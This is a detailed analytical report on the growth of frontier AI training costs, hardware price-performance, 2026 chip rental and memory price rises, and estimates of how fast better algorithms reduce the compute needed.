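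Up to Grok 4, then, the cost of the most expensive training run grew at a rate between the two published ones. At 2.4× a year from GPT-4, the most expensive run would have cost about $300 million by July 2025, and at 3.5× a year, about $730 million. The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting point. Costs rose 2.9× a year from GPT-3, which cost $2 million in May 2020, to Grok 4, but only 2.4× a year if the starting point is OpenAI Five, which came five months earlier and cost twice as much.

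The $500 million estimate for Grok 4 may not be comparable with the one for GPT-4, because it seems to reflect rental prices rather than depreciation. It works out at about $2 for each of the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI inferred, which is within the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for renting a comparable chip. For the models in the 2024 study, rental prices gave costs about twice as high as depreciation did. If the same holds for Grok 4, its cost on the basis used for GPT-4 was about $250 million, and growth between the two models was 2.2× a year instead of 3.0×.

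It is also unclear whether the year without a new record reflects a pause in spending growth or a lack of disclosure. The table has no cost for Grok 3 or GPT-4.5, two of the three largest known runs, or for any 2026 model. I therefore put more weight on the rise up to Grok 4 than on the flat year after it. The evidence up to mid-2025 supports growth of roughly 2.4× a year for frontier models of all kinds since 2016, and of about 3× to 4× for language models since 2020. The evidence after mid-2025 is too thin to support any rate.

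### What the cost of the final run leaves out

The main estimate by Cottier and colleagues leaves out the cost of experiments, failed runs, staff, data, data-centre buildings and interest on hardware loans.

Cottier and colleagues count fine-tuning, along with experiments, as part of the wider development effort rather than the final training run. This made little difference for the models they studied, which had little post-training, but it matters more now because it could miss much of the cost of models that go through large amounts of reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu include both pre-training and post-training in the final training run, so the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing.

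To estimate the full cost of developing a model, Cottier and colleagues studied GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed that total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this multiplier on a few disclosures. For example, OPT-175B's developers estimated that their total cost was about twice that of the main run, and smaller versions of BLOOM used about 63% of the compute for that family of models.

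Research and engineering staff made up 29–49% of development costs, including equity, compared with 47–64% for hardware and 2–6% for energy. Without equity, the staff portion drops to 19–33%. These percentages are rough because Cottier and colleagues inferred working time from lists of contributors. For most models, they assumed that a typical contributor had spent about 20% of their time on the project. Gemini Ultra, which lists 941 contributors, has the highest staff percentage, which they suspect is unusually high.

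Including staff costs would probably have little effect on measured growth, at least up to GPT-4. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Staff costs stayed at about the same share of the total.

Experiments are another matter. In the March 2026 analysis mentioned earlier, Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with everything that three companies spent on compute for research and development:

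| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of each company's released models, converted it to dollars using assumed rental prices and chip utilisation, and divided the result by the disclosed spending. They allowed three months between the spending and a model's release.

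The share of R&D spending that went to final runs is least certain for MiniMax. About 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, but that is too low because it excludes their final runs and still counts the experiments behind them. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only compute from outside suppliers. Even with large errors in these estimates, final runs would be a minority of R&D spending at all three companies.

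These are shares of spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of the computation. This is because chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix a failed job, but developers work hard to keep them busy during a final run.

It is unclear whether total R&D spending has grown faster than spending on final training runs. The 2.2× multiplier implies that final runs made up about 45% of development compute for models up to 2023, compared with about 10% at OpenAI in 2024. A fall that large would mean that R&D spending grew far faster than spending on final runs. But the comparison exaggerates the change, perhaps by a lot, because the multiplier covers only the work behind one model, while OpenAI's total also includes basic research and models that it never released. The cost estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 can't show whether final runs' share changed, because Cottier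 and colleagues applied the same multiplier to both.

Company accounts offer some further evidence. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of serving users, so they could grow quickly even if R&D spending did not. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. That training spending is eight times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run.

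A wider definition would therefore probably show spending growing at least as fast as it has for final runs, and faster since mid-2025, when the record for a single run stopped rising but company budgets kept growing. That conclusion seems fairly safe, but nobody has published the multi-year series for R&D compute alone that would be needed to calculate the rate.

### Training spending and capital expenditure

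Capital expenditure, the money that companies put into data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, is a poor measure of training spending, though news reports often use it to illustrate the growth of AI spending. It records the full price of a chip when a company buys it, so GPT-4's hardware would count as $800 million instead of $40 million.

The company that buys the chips is also often different from the one that uses them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, the purchase appears in Microsoft's capital expenditure and the rent in OpenAI's compute bill. Adding the two figures would count the same chips twice.

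Many of the chips are used for work other than frontier training, such as answering users' questions, running services for other cloud customers, or choosing the posts and advertisements that people see on social media. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used about 10–15%. Both estimates include serving users as well as training.

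Capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has grown about 1.7× a year. OpenAI's compute bill has grown much faster. It was about $16 billion in 2025, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would be $50 billion in 2026. Both rates can hold for a while because OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a larger share of the world's computing capacity. Training costs also grew faster than capital expenditure, since even the lowest estimate for final training runs up to mid-2025 is above 1.7× a year.

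## How much more computation does a dollar buy each year?

In her 2020 forecast, Cotra assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years. Epoch AI's latest estimate, for chips sold between 2023 and 2025, is that it doubles every 1.7 years, or grows 49% a year. But rents for many existing chips rose in 2026, so developers who had to rent at the new prices got less computation per dollar than a year earlier.

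### Earlier estimates

Before 2022, estimates of how long price-performance takes to grow tenfold ranged from about 5 to 15 years. To narrow this range, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu gathered data for Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) on 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip on which developers train most AI models) released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each GPU's peak speed with 32-bit numbers by its price. This ratio doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of 33% a year and close to Cotra's assumption.

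Among the 26 GPUs in the sample that AI researchers commonly used, price-performance grew 40% a year, doubling every 2.07 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu didn't trust this faster rate because the interval around the doubling time ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and they suspected that researchers had moved towards better-value chips over time. They thought a doubling time of less than two years was implausible given their data.

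A later estimate for leading data-centre hardware, from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), was slightly lower. Epoch AI calculated the price of each chip by dividing the inflation-adjusted price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so it included the chip's share of the server and the links between chips.

### Weighting chips by sales

In an ordinary trend line, a chip that hardly anyone bought counts as much as one that sold in the millions. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate avoids this by using sales data for 24 types of chip. For each quarter, it calculates:

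performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

This is an average weighted by spending. If one chip takes 80% of the money in a quarter, it gets 80% of the weight.

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the length of each number in bits. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. If it can do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, its score is the same, so speed gained only by halving the length of the numbers does not raise the score.

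On this measure, performance per dollar in constant 2025 dollars rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters shows growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

The growth was far from smooth. It was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures show why:

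| Quarter | Share of spending on Blackwell chips | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q2 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, and a dollar bought more computation only because prices slowly fell. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After mid-2024, buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, which includes the GB300. That chip offers about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

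A three-year window contains only one change of chip generation, so the growth rate depends on how it is calculated. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives about 40% a year. Comparing yearly averages gives about 53%, because chips bought in 2024 provided 23% more computation per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 provided 91% more than those bought in 2024. The published interval reflects the scatter of the quarters around the trend, but not the possibility that 2023 to 2025 was an unusual period.

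### A nine-year comparison

Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. The GB300 is roughly 200 times as powerful and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. The GB300 first appears in the sales data in 2025, nine years after the P100. The ninth root of each factor gives its yearly growth:

| | Growth over nine years | Yearly growth |
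|---|---|---|
| Performance | 200× | 1.80× |
| Price | 5.5× | 1.21× |
| Performance per dollar | 37× | 1.49× |

The last figure is again 49% a year, which suggests that the Blackwell launch alone doesn't explain the recent rate. But the comparison uses only two chips, and its starting point raises the figure. At the 33% a year that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found, the gain over nine years would have been about 13×.

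Part of the growth comes from starting with the P100, which came out just before a large improvement in chip design. In 2017, Nvidia began adding Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is most of what AI training requires. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a first-generation Tensor Core could do 64 multiplications and additions per tick of the chip's clock. A chip maker can make that switch only once, though later Tensor Cores handle larger blocks.

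### Number formats

Numbers stored in fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip of a given size can process more of them. Estimates of hardware progress differ largely because researchers treat this gain differently.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years and the 32-bit performance every 1.67 years, while release prices doubled every five years. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 41% a year at 16 bits and 32% at 32 bits. The 32-bit rate almost exactly matches the 2022 estimate, which came from quite a different sample.

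"Huang's law" is a claim by Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang that GPUs become 25 times faster every five years. The comparisons behind it nearly double the apparent rate of progress by using 16-bit speeds for older chips and speeds at as few as 4 bits for newer ones. Chipmakers also can't keep reducing the number of bits for long.

Even for the same set of chips, the growth in computation per dollar depends on the number format used to measure speed. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of AI-generated content, uses Epoch AI's hardware data, in which the price of a fixed amount of 16-bit computing speed fell by 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 43% more computation each year (1 ÷ 0.70). With each chip priced at the shortest format it supports, the price fell by 41% a year, which means 69% more computation per dollar.

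| Estimate | Chips | Number format | Yearly growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% |
| Rahman | Leading data-centre hardware, with servers | – | about 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues (performance ÷ price) | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, mid-2000s to 2025 | 32-bit | 32% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues (performance ÷ price) | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, mid-2000s to 2025 | 16-bit | 41% |
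| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | 43% |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data-centre GPUs | Shortest supported | 69% |
| Epoch AI | Chips sold, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for length | 49% |

The estimate of 49% a year is not far above other recent estimates for AI chips. It is higher than the older figure of about 30% mostly because of differences in number format, choice of chips and treatment of servers.

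None of these rates exactly measures growth in the FLOP per dollar that, multiplied by spending, gives training compute. Training compute counts 16-bit and 32-bit operations alike. If 8-bit operations count the same way, a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can double the FLOP that each dollar buys. The 49% rate excludes this gain by design. If the industry made that move over five years, the gain would be about 15% a year, which compounds with the 49% to make FLOP per dollar grow about 71% a year.

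### Margins and in-house chips

A chip's price also depends on how much profit its seller makes. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. At a margin of 75%, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the same chip would sell for $20,000, and buyers would get twice as much computation per dollar without any technical progress.

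Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices these chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. Much of this lead may come from excluding a seller's margin from the TPU's price. If Google sold the chip at a 75% margin, or four times its cost, the ratio would drop to about 1.5. Google pays the lower price, so the 5.9 figure applies to models that Google trains, but not to those of a developer who rents TPUs.

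In-house chips raise average performance per dollar more than they raise its growth rate. Performance per dollar trends upward by 48% a year for the five Nvidia chip lines alone that Epoch AI's table lists separately, almost the same as for all chips.

Export rules have also lowered the average. The H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to sell in China, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for about a tenth of all spending in early 2025. Without it, the average for that quarter would have been about 9% higher.

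### From peak performance to a training run

A chip reaches its peak speed only when every arithmetic unit works on every clock cycle. During training, the units have to wait for numbers from memory and results from other chips, so large runs typically achieve only 30–50% of the peak.

Waiting for memory has become a bigger problem because arithmetic has improved faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, compared with every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic. At those rates, the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one number grows about fourfold every five years. To keep the chip busy, programmers have to make it reuse each number that many more times. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a similar gap, which engineers call the memory wall. The links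 between chips have improved too. Nvidia's own connection carries seven times as much data to and from an H100 as the standard one.

Utilisation distorts the growth estimates only if it changes over time. A fall from 40% to 30% over three years, for example, would reduce growth of 49% a year to about 35%.

Peak speed may, however, understate how much better the newest hardware is for the reinforcement-learning part of a training run, in which the model generates answers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an Epoch AI index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Peak speed is a more reasonable guide for ordinary pre-training, which depends more on arithmetic.

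Peak performance divided by purchase price also omits electricity, cooling and infrastructure, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) cautions. In the cost model of Cottier and colleagues, chips make up only 44% of the cost of a training run. If chips become 49% better value each year and everything else only 30%, the whole run becomes about 38% better value. For a training run, 30% to 50% a year is therefore a safer range than the headline 49%.

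### Rents rose in 2026

All of these estimates are for buying new chips. Many developers rent chips instead, and in 2026 the rental price of the same chip rose.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. It reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals.

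An H100 running at 40% of its peak does about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At a rent of $1.70 an hour, a dollar buys about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. When the rent rises 38%, to $2.35, a dollar buys about 6.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 28% less.

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract was $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. It fell from the midpoint of that range, $3.05, to $1.70 by October 2025, so a dollar rented about 26% more computation each year. The rise to $2.35 by March 2026 reversed only part of that fall and returned the price to its spring 2024 level.

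Other reports also show increases, but the sizes vary widely. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites Chinese sources who thought talk of a 40% increase was exaggerated. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives figures from the price tracker Ornn. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report, uses an index from the startup Liquid Compute. The B200 and B300 in the table are Blackwell chips.

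| Measure | Chip | Period | Change in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% |
| SemiAnalysis, composite index | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | –1% |
| Chinese sources, via TrendForce | H100 | since October 2025 | +20–30% |
| Ornn, via Asianet Newsable | H100 | January to October 2026 | +35% |
| Ornn, via Asianet Newsable | B200 | January to October 2026 | +120% |
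| Ornn, via Asianet Newsable | H200 | January to October 2026 | +160% |
| Liquid Compute, via The Business Times | B300 | November 2025 to November 2026 | +58% |

The two SemiAnalysis rows differ even though they cover the same chip over the same months. The composite index includes on-demand prices, which cloud companies post publicly for customers who rent by the hour. SemiAnalysis explains that companies seldom change these prices, so when demand rises they sell out, as they had by February 2026. The listed price then stays the same even though nobody can rent a chip at that price.

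Measures of the rental price also differ at a given moment. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), completed H100 rentals cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. For the B300 in late November, Liquid Compute's figure was $7.19 an hour, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $10.85. An index that follows a group of chips can also move because the group changes. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), the median posted price of the newest chips rises from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour in two years, but providers added and removed models over that time, so some of the rise may come from more expensive chips entering the list. S&P Global Energy gave the difficulty of comparing prices as a reason for the daily GPU price assessments it announced.

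Rental prices have risen, though the size of the increase is less clear. Observer reports that, according to Nvidia, customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips paid up to twice their original rate. Nvidia and SemiAnalysis, which helps to arrange rentals, both have some interest in portraying chips as scarce, but price lists also show increases. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October and its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50.

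Nebius's prices also show that renters may get little of a new chip's advantage. A B200 has a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 2.25 times that of an H100, and rents for 1.9 times as much. A renter who switches therefore gets only about a fifth more peak computation per dollar. By contrast, at Epoch AI's purchase prices, the similar GB200 provides about 75% more per dollar than the H100.

Chip rents began to fall in November. A US rule that took effect on the 19th requires licences for certain overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers, and Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* explains that operators who had bought B300s for those customers had to find new ones. Liquid Compute's B300 index fell 7% in under a month. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. It found that multi-year rents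 for some advanced chips had dropped 30–40% within weeks, according to Cailian Press's *Nvidia chip rental prices reportedly plunge by up to 40%* (2026, in Chinese), which also reports that SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising. He sells such clusters, so he is not a neutral source, but if he is right, the fall has not yet helped frontier developers.

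### The memory shortage

Demand was probably the main reason for the rise. SemiAnalysis points to AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more computation than chatbots, and to image and video generation. A shortage of memory chips also made it harder to increase supply.

Every AI server needs memory, and in early 2026 one common type cost about four times as much as a year earlier and another about five times as much. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres because they no longer expected to earn enough from them. Owners of H100s already in data centres didn't need to buy more memory for them, and could charge more because fewer new servers arrived to compete with them.

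The shortage raised purchase prices as well. The New Indian Express reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell chip for workstations, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 by the time of the newspaper's report. At the later price, a dollar buys 46% less computation from the same chip. Developers don't train frontier models on this chip, but its price rise shows that chips don't always get cheaper with age, although cost models tend to assume they do. TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027.

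### Who pays more

When rents rise, some of the growth in spending buys no additional computation. If a developer rents all its chips on one-year contracts and doubles its chip-hours in a year when rents rise by 38%, it spends 2.76 times as much for twice the computation. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the growth in its spending comes from higher rents. In the identity, the rent increase raises spending and lowers FLOP per dollar by the same factor, so training compute is unaffected.

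A company that bought its chips in 2024 has already paid for them, and its main running cost is electricity. Higher chip rents may even make its computation look cheaper in its accounts, because if old chips stay valuable, the company can spread their purchase price over more years and charge less of it to each training run. Asianet Newsable reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that put rents in October 2026 at 9% to 143% above what they would have been if chips lost their value evenly over six years.

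OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, but the H100 index doesn't reliably show what they pay. SemiAnalysis says that AI labs dominate the market for four- to five-year contracts, which fix the price in advance, while one-year contracts mostly reflect demand from smaller customers. A lab with a long contract pays more only when it renews or needs extra chips. Smaller developers and academic groups rent for short periods, so the price increase affected them first and most.

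The method of measuring cost also matters here. A jump in rents raises estimates based on rental prices by the full amount, but doesn't change those based on a fixed rate of depreciation. The Grok 4 estimate seems to be based on rental prices. For runs in 2026, the two methods could give different figures for the growth of spending even when every detail of the hardware is the same.

Companies that own their chips avoid price increases only until they need new ones. Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, cites reports that Nvidia has told large customers to expect prices 15–17% higher for servers shipping in early 2027, because of the cost of memory. A 17% price increase would reduce a 49% annual gain in performance per dollar to 27%.

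## How fast do better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed?

Estimates of how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed run from less than 2× a year to about 60×, a much wider range than the estimates for spending or chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this rate as an input to a model of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more compute. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the model's answer, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

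Almost all the estimates are observational. Researchers use one of two methods to calculate a yearly rate from records of models that developers have already trained.

### Tracking the least compute

The simpler method starts with a fixed level of capability, such as a test score. The researcher lists every model that reaches this level and keeps only those that used less compute than all earlier models on the list. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of their compute against release date gives the yearly reduction. For example, if the least compute used to reach the level was 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and 10²³ FLOP in 2025, the compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2× a year.

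Hernandez and Brown used this method for image recognition. They trained later classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which had the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images. This took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a reduction of 1.7× a year.

Hernandez and Brown knew the compute unusually well because they ran most of the training themselves, but small choices still affected the result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Reducing the size of each training adjustment more smoothly often made the later classifiers look two to four times more efficient.

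For language models, the rate of reduction depends heavily on the capability level chosen. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tracked the least compute needed to match three older models. That minimum halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2 (a 4.1× reduction per year), every 6.9 months for DeepMind's Gopher (3.3×) and every 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM (1.7×).

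Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much higher rates for models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that combines several benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for each of several index levels. The median reduction in compute across levels was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher considered more informative was about 60×. One level gave 30,000×, which affects an average far more than a median. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

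Extreme rates like this appear because each line depends on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a reduction of 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year. The gap in compute reflects the difference between OpenAI and xAI much more than a month of progress.

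### Fitting a statistical model

The other method uses all the models, including those that set no record. Researchers assume a formula that relates performance to compute and date, fit it to the data, and calculate how much compute one year of progress saves. Erdil and Besiroglu introduced this method to the field in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which found that the compute needed for image recognition halved about every nine months (95% interval 3.6 to 25.4 months).

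In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trained on. They measured performance by the model's loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next token of unfamiliar text. They then added the date:

*L* = *E* + *A* × e^(–*pt*) ÷ *N*^α + *B* × e^(–*qt*) ÷ *D*^β

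| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *L* | The model's loss |
| *N*, *D* | Its number of parameters and of training tokens |
| *t* | Years since a reference date |
| *E* | The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data |
| *A*, *B* | The size of the errors due to limited parameters and limited data |
| α, β | How quickly those errors shrink as parameters and data increase |
| *p*, *q* | How quickly those errors shrink each year with parameters and data held constant |

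The rates *p* and *q* represent progress in methods. (Ho and colleagues write them as α and β with the subscript "year".) One year of progress reduces the first error by as much as multiplying the parameters by e^(*p*/α) would, and the second by as much as multiplying the data by e^(*q*/β) would. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so effective compute grows by both factors together:

yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency = e^(*p*/α + *q*/β)

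The best fit has *p* = 0.004, α = 0.068, *q* = 0.036 and β = 0.040. The exponent is therefore 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96, and e^0.96 is about 2.6. Ho and colleagues also refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data. In the median result, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3× to 1.8× a year. Later writers usually round the central estimate to 3×.

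In this fit, nearly all the progress comes from needing less data. That result is weak because neither *p* nor *q* alone differs reliably from zero. Resamples with a higher value for one tend to have a lower value for the other, and only their combined effect is stable. The formula also doesn't separate the effects of better data from those of algorithms that learn more from the same data.

Ho and colleagues compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two sets of Wikipedia text and the older Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, close to the main result, but their 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is equivalent to the compute needed falling by a factor of between 256 and 1.6 per year.

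Data from more models would not entirely remove this uncertainty, because newer models usually have both better methods and more compute. If every model were exactly one year newer and five times larger than the last, it would be impossible to tell whether better methods or more compute had improved performance. The estimate therefore depends on models that break this pattern, such as small recent models and old models that were large for their time.

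### One scale for many benchmarks

A test that is hard for today's models is usually impossible for those of five years ago, and the reverse problem arises with old tests, on which every recent model scores nearly 100%. To compare models over a longer period, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that capability *C* depends on training compute *F* as follows:

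*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the capability gained from a proportional increase in compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute.

To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. With this value, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

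Because *k* is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the estimate a lot. If *b* rises by 0.3 a year, a *k* of 0.20 gives 4.5× a year and a *k* of 0.12 gives 12×. Of the three model families, LLaMA 2 had the highest *k*, with an estimate of 4× a year, and LLaMA 3.1 had the lowest, with 20×. The range is 1× to 50× when the statistical error in each estimate is included. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 result less than the others but found no reason to exclude it.

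They also tried several alternatives:

- Estimating *k* from all models with known compute, instead of three families, gave 2.7× a year for the most capable models. Ho and colleagues expect this to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fitted line credits compute with some of the gain from methods.
- Following the models with the best methods (the highest *b*) instead of the most capable ones gave about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.
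- Tracking the least compute in ten bands of capability gave anything from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

Epoch AI's February 2026 essay on software progress lists another variant, a least-squares fit that gives 20× a year (95% interval 7× to 40×). Central estimates from a single dataset can therefore range from below 3× to 20× a year, depending on the method of analysis.

### Prices, and estimates from 2026

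Prices for using models provide separate evidence that doesn't require guessing their training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and late 2025. They counted all the tokens each model used, since models that reason at length can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5× to 10× a year.

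Some of this fall came from cheaper hardware and from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can download these models and sell access to them, so prices should stay close to costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3× a year that they attribute to algorithms.

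This result agrees with the 2024 estimate, but it measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. The two can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, which takes more training compute but produces a model that needs little compute to run. The price data also cover little more than a year and a half, and the result varies greatly by performance level. Across all models, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores on one science benchmark and by a factor of 1.7 in the lowest.

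*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the largest dataset so far, covering 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It fits a statistical model to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Unlike the earlier studies, it estimates a separate level of efficiency for each major developer, so its estimate of progress over time includes only the progress that developers shared.

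Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of the dataset (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly rate is about 3.5×. On a mathematics benchmark the factor was 11, or about 4.4× a year.

Most other publications from 2026 reuse older figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6× a year, citing a 2024 study. That range matches the 95% interval that Ho and colleagues published that year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3× to 60×. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, had no newer estimate of the yearly rate by late November 2026.

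In the February essay, Anson Ho, the first author of both Ho studies, put progress at around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This was his best guess counting all training compute, including post-training, and he added that it might be different on another day.

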